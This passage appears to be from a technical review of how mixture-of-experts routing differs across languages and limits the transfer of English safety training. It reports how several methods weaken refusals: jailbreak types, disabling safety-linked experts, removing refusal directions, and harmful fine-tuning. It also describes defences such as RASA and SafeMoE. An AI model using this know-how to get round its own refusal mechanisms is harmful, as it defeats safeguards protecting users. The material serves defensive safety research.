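The early divergence appears without the normalisation in at least one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a plain Jensen–Shannon divergence and counted which experts the router selected in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare Hebrew with English in the base version of the model, before any instruction or safety training, in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*. Both found that routing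 was most similar across languages in the middle layers and less similar at either end. Bar Joseph and colleagues also tested Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model that mixes MoE layers with other kinds of layer. Routing for Hebrew and English again differed most in the deepest layers, but they report the early difference only for Qwen. The evidence for language-specific routing is therefore more consistent near the output than near the input.

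### Routing and comprehension

Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, uses passages from FLORES, so Bandarkar and colleagues could compare each language's routing divergence with how well the model understands the same texts. In the middle layers, languages with better comprehension scores had lower divergence from English. The correlation (r) was between −0.95 and −0.80 throughout OLMoE's middle layers and weakest in GPT-OSS-20B, at −0.60 to −0.40, with Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE in between. In Bambara, a West African language in which the models scored close to chance, divergence stayed high at every depth.

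With only 12 languages, a correlation of −0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.94 to −0.42, and a correlation of −0.5 has one of about −0.83 to +0.10. The relationship in OLMoE is therefore well supported, but the one in GPT-OSS-20B could be due to chance at any single layer.

A correlation also does not show that similar routing improves comprehension. More text in a language could improve comprehension and separately bring the language's routing closer to English. Similarity between languages is another possible cause, but Bandarkar and colleagues found that it explains only a small part of the trend. The trend looks much the same when they measure divergence from French or Chinese instead of English.

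### A small pool of experts near the output

Bandarkar and colleagues measured how concentrated routing is by calculating the entropy of the router's weights for each token. Entropy fell across the layers in every language, meaning that routing became more concentrated with depth. It fell much faster in languages other than English, with a sharp drop at the final layer.

Low entropy means that the router strongly favours a few experts for one token, but not necessarily the same experts for the next. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore drew 500 random pairs of tokens from each sentence and calculated each pair's expert overlap, which is the number of experts both tokens use divided by the number that at least one of them uses. In the toy layer described earlier, one token went to experts 1 and 2 and another to experts 4 and 2. They share one expert out of three, so their overlap is 1/3. Overlap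 was generally higher in other languages than in English, and much higher in the last layers. The languages with the fewest resources had the highest overlap.

In the layers near the output, a Swahili sentence uses few experts, while an English sentence uses many. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that load balancing causes this difference. When most of the training text is English, the load-balancing penalty pushes the model to spread English tokens over many experts. A language that makes up a tiny part of each batch can rely on a few experts without unbalancing the load.

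Bar Joseph and colleagues found the same concentration when they measured how evenly the model uses its experts across a whole collection of texts. With 128 experts, perfectly even use gives an entropy of 7 bits. In most layers of Qwen's base model, both Hebrew and English had about 5.0 to 5.5 bits, but in the final layers Hebrew fell well below English. Japanese showed a similar drop. Chen and colleagues class Japanese as a high-resource language, so this concentration is probably not limited to languages with little text.

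Further training in a language can widen the set of experts it uses. Bar Joseph and colleagues continued pretraining both their models on text that was 60% Hebrew and 40% English. Hebrew then used the experts more evenly than English did in most layers. The drop in the last layers partly remained in Qwen but largely disappeared in Nemotron.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that multilingual pretraining increased the average divergence between languages in OLMoE's final layers, which seems to show the opposite. But OLMoE initially sent all the non-English languages to much the same experts. Training may have separated these languages from one another while bringing them somewhat closer to English, and the average over all pairs would still rise.

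### Which languages share experts

Chen and colleagues compared 13 languages at the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found clusters with similar routing. Russian clustered with Ukrainian, for example, and Japanese with both written forms of Chinese. Japanese and Chinese share many written characters but belong to different language families, so their cluster does not fit the researchers' description of routing as following language families.

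Khandelwal and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in the final layer of their retrained OLMoE. Pairs of languages that shared more tokens tended to have lower routing divergence, with a rank correlation of −0.56. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.46 for geographic distance, the best of the other measures, and only 0.11 for language family. Hindi and Marathi, which share about 90% of their tokens, had very similar routing. English and Dutch are both Germanic but share only about 9% of their tokens, and their routing differed widely.

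This makes sense because a token shared by two languages starts with the same embedding in both. But shared vocabulary leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the direct comparison comes from a single small model.

### Experts for languages and experts for tasks

Routing divergence and similar measures describe a whole layer. To find individual specialised experts, Bandarkar and colleagues calculate the share of tokens for which the router selects each expert, then subtract the expert's share on a baseline, the English FLORES sentences. Most experts have a difference close to zero, and a few stand out. An expert counts as specialised for non-English text if its difference exceeds a threshold in any one language. For example, if the router selects an expert for 45% of Swahili tokens and 10% of English ones, the difference is 0.35, so the expert would count as specialised at a threshold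 of 0.3.

The same calculation identifies experts for mathematics and medicine, using English maths problems and English medical instructions instead of the Swahili text. At a threshold of 0.3 or higher, no expert in any of the four models was specialised for both non-English text and one of these tasks. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models process language and task knowledge separately.

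In a single model, finding no overlap is only weak evidence that the experts for mathematics and for non-English text are separate. GPT-OSS-20B has 768 routed experts, of which 9 were specialised for mathematics and 63 for non-English text. Two random sets of those sizes would have no expert in common about 46% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the same result appeared in four models and two subjects. The result also depends on a strict threshold, so experts with a moderate preference for both could still exist.

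Experts for non-English text are rarer and less strongly specialised in the middle layers, while task experts are spread more evenly over the model, which also suggests that the two kinds are separate. Routing for English text about medicine or mathematics differs most from routing for general English text in the middle layers, where routing differs least between languages, although the effect of subject is weaker. The separation between language and task may not extend to harmful content, since Kompella and Mahajan found that the experts associated with harm in the layers near Sarvam-30B's output differ between English and the Indian languages.

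Chen and colleagues used another definition in their study of Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each layer, they took the 15 experts that each of ten languages used most. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of the expert's use, after adjusting for the amount of text. If all ten languages used an expert equally, each would account for 10%. Exclusive experts were common in early and late layers and rare in the middle. High-resource languages such as French and German had very few. According to the main text, English and Chinese had the most, but according to an appendix, low-resource languages did, so it is unclear from this study how the number depends on resources.

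Bar Joseph and colleagues report that 72 of Qwen's 128 experts lean towards either Hebrew or English. This count is hard to interpret because they average the preference of each numbered expert over all the layers, but expert 17 in one layer and expert 17 in the next are unrelated networks.

Training experiments show that a language depends on shared experts as well as its own. Khandelwal and colleagues adapted their multilingual OLMoE to six more languages by updating a few experts in the last two layers and the routers in those layers. For each new language, they chose experts that a related language used more than any other language did, such as those most tied to Hindi for Marathi. This training raised average accuracy on a grammar test from 76.9% to 78.7%. Also updating five widely shared experts per layer raised it to 83.6%, while updating more language-specific experts instead gave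 77.7%.

### Switching off language-specific experts

Routing could differ between languages without affecting what a model does. Chen and colleagues tested this by preventing the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B from selecting a language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers. They gave the model problems from MGSM, a set of school-level maths problems in several languages. The table shows accuracy and the share of answers in the language of the question, both in percent.

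| Measure | No change | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| Accuracy, Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Accuracy, French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Answers in Bengali | 97.6 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 24.8 |
| Answers in French | 88.0 | 89.6 | 88.4 | 3.6 |

The model often misread questions in Bengali and Swahili without its early exclusive experts. Without the late ones, it still solved the French problems but almost never answered in French, so the late experts in French affect the language of the answer much more than the reasoning. Accuracy in Bengali and Swahili also fell without the late experts, but the size of the drop is uncertain because a more detailed table in the paper gives late-layer accuracies of 76.4% for Bengali and 30.4% for Swahili.

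The intervention had little effect in the middle layers, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that those layers work independently of language. But each language has few exclusive experts there, so the intervention also removed fewer experts. The small effect agrees with the routing measurements but adds little independent support.

### Promoting the experts that English uses

Bandarkar and colleagues took the middle-layer experts specialised for a task in English and made the router more likely to select them when the model did the task in other languages. This should improve performance in those languages if the middle layers hold task knowledge that the model fails to access when working in them.

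A soft version of the intervention adds half a standard deviation of the layer's scores to the chosen expert's score, so the router is more likely to select it. A hard version raises the expert's score to the highest in the layer, which almost guarantees that the router selects it. Both change the score before the softmax, so they also increase the weight given to the expert's output. The router still chooses most of each token's experts as it did before.

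The table gives accuracy on MGSM in percent. The average covers ten languages other than English, with 250 problems in each.

| Model | Layers changed | Experts promoted | Non-English average | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 22 | 76.4 → 78.0 | 95.2 → 94.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 12 | 57.5 → 58.9 | 88.0 → 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4–19 of 24 | 9 | 68.9 → 71.5 | 89.6 → 89.2 |

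The same approach raised the average score on medical questions in 13 languages by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Bandarkar and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant across languages, but results for individual languages were erratic. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on MGSM rose by 9.6 points in Swahili and fell by 2.8 in Chinese. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it fell by 4.4 points in Thai.

The choice of layers mattered more than the strength of the intervention. Extending the intervention slightly beyond the middle layers reduced accuracy instead of raising it. Suppressing experts never helped, and the harm it did also depended on the layer. The models could lose many of their non-English experts in the middle layers, or their task experts in the early and late layers, without much damage. Suppressing non-English experts in the early and late layers, or task experts in the middle layers, caused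 a large drop in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues got a similar result with a different selection of experts. They promoted experts in layers 10 to 39 of Qwen3-30B-A3B according to how strongly each was associated with English, and tested the model on the easiest part of PolyMath, another multilingual maths benchmark. Average accuracy in six languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7%. Promoting experts associated with Chinese instead raised it to 81.5%. The same kind of steering lowered the average by 1.2 points when applied to early layers and by 1.1 points when applied to late ones.

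Swahili accounts for most of the improvement from steering with English. It gained 7.2 points, while the other five languages gained an average of 0.8. Chen and colleagues report the result for the steering strength that worked best, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would with a strength fixed in advance. They argue that steering works better between related languages, but German gained nothing from English and 0.8 points from Chinese. Every score is a multiple of 0.8, as it would be with 125 problems per language, so a difference of 0.8 is probably a single problem.

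Both sets of gains are small, but they support the limited causal claim that the models had knowledge in their middle layers that they used less fully in languages other than English, and that changing only the routing brought some of it into use. The fall in English accuracy on MGSM helps to rule out the simpler explanation that promoting maths experts improves maths in every language.

In Bandarkar and colleagues' test, promoting experts closed between 5% and 13% of the gap to the original English score, which does not show that routing causes most of the difference in performance between languages. Most of the difference may have other causes, such as weaker comprehension in the early layers or weaker attention. Alternatively, the intervention may be too crude to close more of the gap, since it promotes the same few experts for every token, whether or not they are useful for that token.

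Neither Bandarkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured refusal. Solving a maths problem takes many steps, while a refusal often depends on the first token of the answer, so routing could affect refusals more or less than it affects mathematics. A U-shape is also a poor predictor of a model's safety gap. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B both have a clear U-shape, but in the separate tests described earlier the gap was large for Qwen and close to zero for GPT-OSS.

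## How language-dependent routing could limit a safety update

Fine-tuning changes an expert's weights only through the tokens that the expert processes. If English safety examples are never routed to an expert that Hindi depends on, adding more of them will not directly train that expert to refuse. This follows from the mathematics of an MoE layer. How much it limits refusal in Hindi has to be measured, because Hindi also uses parts of the model that the English examples do change.

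### Which experts a safety example updates

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. An MoE layer's output for token t is y_t = Σ g_i(h_t) E_i(h_t), summed over the selected experts. If θ_i stands for the weights of expert i, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ_i = Σ g_i(h_t) (∂E_i(h_t)/∂θ_i)ᵀ ∂L/∂y_t

where the sum runs only over the tokens for which the router selects expert i. The last factor is the effect of the layer's output on the loss, the middle one is the effect of the expert's weights on its own output, and g_i is the routing weight. If no token in the safety data selects the expert, the sum is empty and the gradient is zero. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, draw the same distinction between a part of the gradient that always flows through shared experts and a part that depends on routing.

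In practice, nearly all experts will receive some tokens. An English safety set of 1,000 examples with 100 tokens each contains 100,000 tokens. In a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, each expert would process 6,250 tokens if all were used equally, and an expert selected for only 0.1% of tokens would still process 100. Bandarkar and colleagues also found that English uses many experts near the output. English safety training is therefore more likely to update Hindi's experts weakly than not at all. Adam, the usual training algorithm, further narrows the gap between updates to rarely used and often used experts because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

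The layer also affects which experts training updates. The loss covers only the answer, but attention carries information from the request to the answer, so in most layers training also updates the experts that process the request. In the final layer, an expert's output for a token affects only the prediction of the next token, so training updates only the experts that the router selects while the model is producing the answer. If every refusal in the data is in English, those are the experts the model uses to write English, which makes English training most likely to miss another language's experts in the final layer.

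### A worked example

Suppose a model has a middle and a late MoE layer, each with eight experts, and the router selects two per token with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. English uses experts 1 and 2 in both layers. Hindi uses experts 1 and 3 in the middle layer and experts 5 and 6 in the late one. English safety training moves each expert it updates one unit towards refusal. A language's gain in a layer is the sum of its experts' movements, each multiplied by that expert's routing weight.

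| Layer | Experts for English | Experts for Hindi | Gain in English | Gain in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Late | 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Over both layers, Hindi gains 0.6 and English gains 2.0, so 30% of the update transfers.

Assuming that the experts move equally is a simplification, because each expert's gradient includes its routing weight. If expert 1 moves 0.6 units and expert 2 moves 0.4, English gains 0.52 in the middle layer and Hindi gains 0.36. Hindi gets 69% of the English gain in that layer instead of 60%, because the expert it shares with English moves the most.

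The gains also don't translate directly into refusal rates. If a model needs a total push of 0.5 to refuse a request, it will refuse in both languages, so a test won't reveal the partial transfer. If it needs 1.0, it will refuse in English and comply in Hindi. The same loss of transfer can therefore produce no safety gap in one model and a large one in another, depending partly on how long the developer continued the English training after the model had learned to refuse in English.

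### How the update can still reach Hindi

The example counts only direct updates to routed experts. Hindi and English tokens also pass through the same attention weights and any shared experts. If each layer in the example had a shared expert that moved one unit and contributed at full weight, the total gain would be 4.0 for English and 2.6 for Hindi, or 65% of the English gain.

Meng and colleagues provide some evidence that shared experts can learn to refuse. In four MoE models, they found safety-relevant neurons in shared experts at 63–89% of the density in routed experts. They then trained only the shared experts with DPO, changing 0.06–0.25% of the model's parameters. This cut the attack success rate by up to 60% and lowered the average score on five capability benchmarks by at most 1.4%. The six test conditions were harmful prompts, jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning, each with and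 without neurons removed. None involved a change of language, so transfer to Hindi through shared experts remains an inference. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared experts, so it could not benefit from such transfer.

Even when two languages use the same weights, an update from training in one may not transfer to the other. Suppose a weight matrix W turns an input h into Wh. One training step on an English token changes W by −η δ hᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient at the matrix's output. For a Hindi token with input h′, this changes the output by −η δ (h · h′). The change has the same direction as in English, but its size depends on the dot product of the two inputs.

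If the English token has the vector (1, 2), its dot product with itself is 5. A Hindi token with the vector (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the English token, so it receives 60% of the change. A token with the vector (2, −1) has a dot product of 0 and receives none, even though it passes through the same matrix. This also explains how dense models can have a safety gap, because two languages may use the same weights but represent the same request differently.

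The router is also a matrix, so the same formula applies to it. If English training raises an expert's score for harmful English requests, it also raises that expert's score for harmful Hindi requests, to the extent that the English and Hindi requests produce similar activations. Transfer through attention, the router and common experts should therefore be easiest in the middle layers, where routing, and probably representations, are most similar across languages.

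Finally, a change in the middle layers affects the input to every later layer. In the worked example, Hindi's gain of 0.6 enters the residual stream, which experts 5 and 6 take as input. If earlier training enabled them to turn such a signal into a Hindi refusal, they need no new update. If not, the signal may have little effect, which would matter most if refusal is computed mainly in late layers.

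### Which languages each explanation predicts will fail

A safety gap between languages could arise because safety training in English does not update experts that another language uses, or because the model detects harm only weakly in that language. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | Missing experts | Weak recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Which languages fail | Those sharing few experts with English, even if the model understands them well | Those the model understands poorly, even if their routing resembles English |
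| MoE model compared with a similar dense model | Larger gap in the MoE model | Similar gap in both |
| Ordinary text added in the failing language | Little improvement unless its routing changes | Improvement as comprehension improves |
| Safety examples added in a related language | Improvement where the languages share experts | Improvement where the model represents harm similarly |
| Harmful Hindi request, answered in English | More refusals, if the missed experts are those that write Hindi | Little change |

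Both explanations predict high compliance in low-resource languages. In the middle layers, the languages that models understand worst also tend to have routing that differs most from English, so Bambara would be a poor test case. A better test would use a language that the model understands well but routes differently from English near the output, such as Japanese in Qwen3-30B-A3B, or one that it understands badly but routes much like English.

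Existing results do not fit a simple version of either explanation. Llama 3.1 8B is a dense model with no separate experts, yet it has a large gap in Korean and Japanese, while the MoE model GPT-OSS-20B has almost no gap on direct requests. English safety training may have changed enough of GPT-OSS-20B to make up for differences in routing, or the developer may have also trained it on refusals in other languages.

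A fair comparison of MoE and dense models would need two models of similar ability with the same pretraining and safety data. Training both for safety only in English, then testing them in languages they understand equally well, could show whether routing widens the safety gap between languages.

### Safety training that changes the routing instead

Because the loss depends only on the model's answer, training can also reduce it by routing harmful prompts to other experts instead of correcting the experts that produce the harmful answers. Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut and developed a training method, RASA, to prevent it.

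RASA works with pairs of prompts that have the same harmful aim. One is a plain request that the model refuses, and the other is a jailbreak version that succeeds. Liang and colleagues check the answers again in each round and discard any pair that no longer fits this pattern. For each expert, they then calculate

Δ = P(active | successful jailbreak) − P(active | refused request)

An expert that is active for 30% of the successful jailbreaks and 10% of the refused requests has a score of 0.2. The experts with the highest scores are treated as responsible for the harmful answers.

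Training then alternates between two phases for three rounds. In the expert phase, RASA freezes the routers and all other experts and trains the selected experts to refuse the jailbreak prompts. The frozen routers cannot send these prompts elsewhere, so the loss can fall only if the selected experts change. In the router phase, RASA freezes the experts and trains the routers to route the jailbreaks like the plain requests. This training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average routing weights for the two kinds of prompt, which measures how much one distribution differs from the other.

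The router phase is needed because the selection may miss some harmful experts, and a new jailbreak could still reach them. Changing the experts can also send harmless requests to experts that now refuse more readily. On OLMoE, leaving out the router phase raised over-refusal by 12 percentage points for one type of jailbreak, but the effect was small or absent for the other two.

To test whether ordinary fine-tuning had used the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded how the original OLMoE routed each jailbreak prompt. They then forced the fine-tuned models to use the same routing while processing the prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmless.

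| Jailbreak type | Original model | Full fine-tuning | With original routing | RASA | With original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Nested story | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Much of the gain from full fine-tuning disappeared, but 27% to 49% remained, so fine-tuning had also corrected some of what the experts do. Liang and colleagues found a similar drop of about 40 points in Mixtral-8x7B.

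The table's comparison with RASA is imperfect because RASA shifted the routing of jailbreaks much less than full fine-tuning did, so restoring the original routing changes less in the RASA model. In the fully fine-tuned model, restoring the routing may also send experts inputs that they no longer handle well. Full fine-tuning reduced the use of the experts that RASA identifies as harmful by only 15–18%. The experiment shows that the safety gains depend on the new routing, but not that the model avoids those experts altogether.

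The selected experts account for much of RASA's effect. Restoring only those experts' original weights lowered the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring an equal number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised the share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%.

However, RASA retrains more experts than the paper's description suggests. The paper gives a figure of 10–15% of the experts in each layer, but RASA makes a new selection for every batch. On OLMoE, it selected between 234 and 265 different experts during training, and 86–96% of them were in the first four layers. It therefore retrained at least about 200 of the 256 experts in those layers. Training randomly chosen experts also produced high safety on the jailbreak used in training, although it raised over-refusal by a further 22 to 72 points.

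Training Qwen3-30B-A3B with RASA on all three types of jailbreak raised its share of harmless responses from below 10% to 100% for each type, but over-refusal also rose from 5% to 24%. After RASA training on persuasion alone, Qwen gave harmless responses to only 0% and 6% of jailbreaks of the other two types. With full fine-tuning on persuasion, those figures were 99% and 100%, but the model also refused 97% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Broad transfer alone therefore does not show that a model has learned to recognise harm, since the model may be refusing nearly everything.

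Liang and colleagues report no tests in other languages, so any conclusion about Hindi is an inference. If English training works mainly by changing how harmful English requests are routed, Hindi requests with different activations may not be rerouted and may still use the uncorrected experts. But the new routing could transfer if the router relies on a representation of harm that both languages share. RASA might transfer well through OLMoE's early layers, because Hindi requests could hardly avoid the retrained experts there. Repeating the routing restoration with translated prompts would show how much of the safety in each language depends on changed routing.

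### Whether refusal depends on the choice of expert

A router could produce refusals by sending harmful requests to experts that specialise in refusing. Alternatively, it could choose experts mainly by subject and language, and whichever experts it chose would compute the refusal.

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a few experts have an unusually large effect. Lai and colleagues compared which experts were most active on plain harmful requests and on jailbreak versions of them. They grouped experts that were highly active on both as detecting harm, and those that were highly active only on the plain requests as controlling refusal. To make the selection less dependent on particular prompts, they repeated it on several samples and kept only the experts that were selected every time.

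To test the detection group, they trained simple classifiers on each expert's output. These classifiers distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones better than classifiers trained on random nearby experts. To test the control group, they prevented the router from selecting any expert in that group. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Experts disabled | Before | After |
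|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6 | 71.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 87.4 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2 | 64.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 70.8 | 51.2 |

Disabling 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the refusal rate by 22 points, a large drop given that they are only 0.2% of the model's 6,144 experts. When Lai and colleagues selected experts without repeated sampling, disabling the 15 they identified lowered the rate by only 7 points, so the effect depends on which experts they disable and not just on how many. With the 12 experts disabled, the model still refused more than 70% of harmful requests, so most of its refusals do not depend on those experts.

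Disabling an expert also cannot distinguish between the two possibilities, because it changes the routing and removes the expert's computation at the same time. When the model stopped refusing, some of its answers may have been incoherent rather than harmful.

Lai and colleagues also compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, with the dense Qwen3-32B. Jailbreaks reduced the refusal rate by 48.4 percentage points in the MoE model and 27.8 in the dense one. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the MoE architecture, but it could also arise because the MoE model does less computation per token, using only 3.3 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the dense model.

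The choice of expert has a larger role in research on protecting models during later fine-tuning. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) trained OLMoE on 5,000 examples of dialogue summarisation mixed with 500 harmful examples. The share of unsafe answers on a set of harmful requests rose from 0% to 62%. As training continued, the routing of harmful requests moved further from that of the original safety-trained model, and unsafe answers became more common. Harmless training data also changed the routing and increased unsafe answers, but to a lesser extent.

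Their defence, SafeMoE, adds a penalty when the routing of 100 harmful instructions departs from the original routing. This cut OLMoE's share of unsafe answers from 62% to 5%. In seven other MoE models, 49% to 84% of answers were unsafe after harmful fine-tuning without the defence, compared with at most 8% with it.

The correlation between routing and unsafe answers is weak evidence that one causes the other, because training changes both over time. SafeMoE's results are stronger evidence, but they do not isolate the router's effect. Each layer's routing depends on activations from earlier layers, so a penalty on routing changes also discourages changes to those activations. Preserving the original routing can also preserve only the safety a model already has. When Liang and colleagues tested SafeMoE on jailbreaks that already worked on the original OLMoE, it raised the share of harmless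 responses by just 6 to 8 percentage points.

The RASA experiments separate the effects of routing and expert computation more directly. With only the expert phase, OLMoE gave harmless responses to 100% of the altered-character jailbreaks and 90% of the nested stories. With only the router phase, the figures were 18% and 8%. Changing the experts was therefore usually enough to produce a refusal, but giving a jailbreak the same routing as a refused request was not. At least in OLMoE, most refusals are more likely to come from computation inside experts than from routing, although an expert can contribute only if the router selects it.

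Other studies suggest the same. *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that routing follows the topic of a request more than whether the model refuses it. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that the outputs of single experts carry much of the refusal signal in three MoE models, but that the full residual stream carries more. It also found that the experts more active on harmful prompts were not reliably the ones carrying that signal, which is a reason for caution about selecting experts by their activity alone, as *SAFEx* does.

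The risk for other languages also depends on how evenly refusal is spread across experts. *MESA* (Sun et al., 2026) describes safety as concentrated in a few experts and proposes training that spreads it over more of them. This could help a language that shares some experts with English but not the few that matter most for refusal. It would not help in a layer like the late one in the worked example, where Hindi and English share no experts, unless the training data also reached Hindi's experts.

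If refusal comes mainly from computation inside experts, the expert overlap between English and another language should help predict where English safety training will fail, particularly overlap in the layers that contribute most to refusal. If refusal comes mainly from routing, the better predictor is whether a harmful request changes routing in that language as it does in English. Routing on ordinary sentences, such as those in FLORES, can be used to estimate expert overlap, but not how the router responds to harmful requests.

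## Tests of whether refusal is shared across languages in dense models

Whether safety training in English can teach a model to refuse in Thai depends partly on whether the two languages share a refusal mechanism. Researchers have looked for shared mechanisms mostly in dense models. They find a pattern of activations that accompanies refusal in one language, then check whether it appears in other languages and whether adding it to the model's activations on prompts in those languages makes the model refuse.

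### Finding a direction by difference-in-means

The usual method compares the model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues take 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in a language and record the residual stream at one layer and at one of the last tokens before the answer begins. If μ stands for the average over a set, the direction is

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Averaging cancels much of the variation between prompts and leaves the consistent differences between the two sets. Wang and colleagues calculate a candidate at every layer and at several token positions, then keep the one that influences refusal most.

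Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and the averages were as follows.

| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Direction | Harmless score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (5, 4) | (4, 3) | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Second language | (1, 0) | (3, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | 0.8 | 3.3 |

The score measures how far an activation lies along the English direction. Scaling (4, 3) to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6), so the average harmful English prompt has a score of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths, measures whether they point the same way. Here it is 12.5 / (5 × 2.5) = 1, so the two directions are parallel, although the second is half as long. A third language with the direction (−3, 4) would have a cosine similarity of 0 with English.

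If the model refuses whenever the score is above 4, it refuses the average harmful prompt in English but complies with the average harmful prompt in the second language. Adding (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the scaled English direction, raises every score by 2. The harmful prompt in the second language then scores 5.3 and the model refuses it, while the harmless prompt scores 2.8 and still gets an answer.

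Wang and colleagues call r a refusal direction, and before calculating it they discard harmful prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use the same formula but call the result a harmfulness direction, or harm direction for short. The formula does not separate harmfulness from refusal, because a harmful prompt that the model is about to refuse differs from a harmless one in both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), however, extracted a separate direction for each and added each direction to harmless prompts. The harm direction did not always cause a refusal, and the refusal direction generally caused more refusals than the harm direction did.

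### Similarity, readability and control

Studies of refusal in several languages rely on three kinds of evidence: similar directions, readable information, and a changed answer after steering.

Similar directions in two languages show that harmful and harmless prompts differ in much the same way in both, but not that the model uses this difference to decide whether to refuse. A cosine similarity also needs a baseline, because sampling different prompts gives slightly different directions even within one language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reports a baseline for a different direction, which separates the normal assistant from role-played characters in the dense model Qwen3-32B. Two separate extractions in English had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886. Between languages, similarity to English ranged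 from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Sampling noise therefore explains only a small part of the difference between Swahili and English. Even so, 0.378 is far higher than would be expected by chance. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, two random directions would almost always have a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05.

Information about harm is readable if a simple calculation on the activations, such as the score in the example, separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If a direction computed from English prompts also separates them in Swahili, the model represents harm at least partly the same way in both languages. The model may still not use that information when it answers in Swahili.

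Steering is the only one of the three tests that checks for cause and effect. If adding an English refusal direction makes the model refuse in Thai, the later layers can turn that signal into a Thai refusal. But steering adds the signal artificially, so it doesn't show that a harmful Thai prompt normally produces it.

### Adding a direction from another language

Wang and colleagues tested three dense models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They extracted refusal directions from English, German and Thai prompts and added each direction to the residual stream at a single layer while the model processed harmful prompts in 14 languages. Compliance fell to nearly zero in most languages, regardless of which of the three languages the direction came from.

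Yoruba was the exception. In Gemma, adding the English refusal direction cut compliance with harmful prompts from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, but to 0% in most other languages. Compliance also stayed higher in Yoruba than in other languages with the German and Thai directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to induce refusal in a language where safety alignment does not exist. This conclusion is too strong for Gemma, which refused about four in ten harmful Yoruba prompts before steering and about seven in ten afterwards.

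Removing a direction taken from Chinese, German or Thai, by contrast, raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly every language. Together, the two tests show that refusal in many languages depends on a shared signal, and that adding this signal can produce refusals in many languages. Directions taken from Yoruba transferred poorly, although they transferred somewhat better in Gemma than in the other two models.

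The addition test measures only answers to harmful prompts, so it cannot show whether the model still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the two-dimensional example, adding four times the scaled direction instead of twice would raise the harmless prompt's score in the second language from 0.8 to 4.8, and the model would refuse it too. Near-zero compliance after steering is therefore good evidence that languages share a way of producing refusals, but not that they share a way of recognising harm.

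### Whether poor separation explains the gap

Llama complies with harmful prompts far more often in Korean than in English, which is surprising if refusal directions work in most languages. Wang and colleagues found that the directions are approximately parallel across languages, with similarity in Llama peaking around layer 12. In their explanation, harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together along these directions outside English, so the model often fails to classify a prompt as clearly harmful. In their plots, the harmful prompts that the model answered lie between the harmless prompts and the harmful prompts that it refused.

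They measure the separation with silhouette scores. For each prompt, let a be the average distance to the other prompts in its own group, harmful or harmless, and b the average distance to the prompts in the other group. The prompt's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A prompt with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 0.25. The average over all prompts is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

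| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
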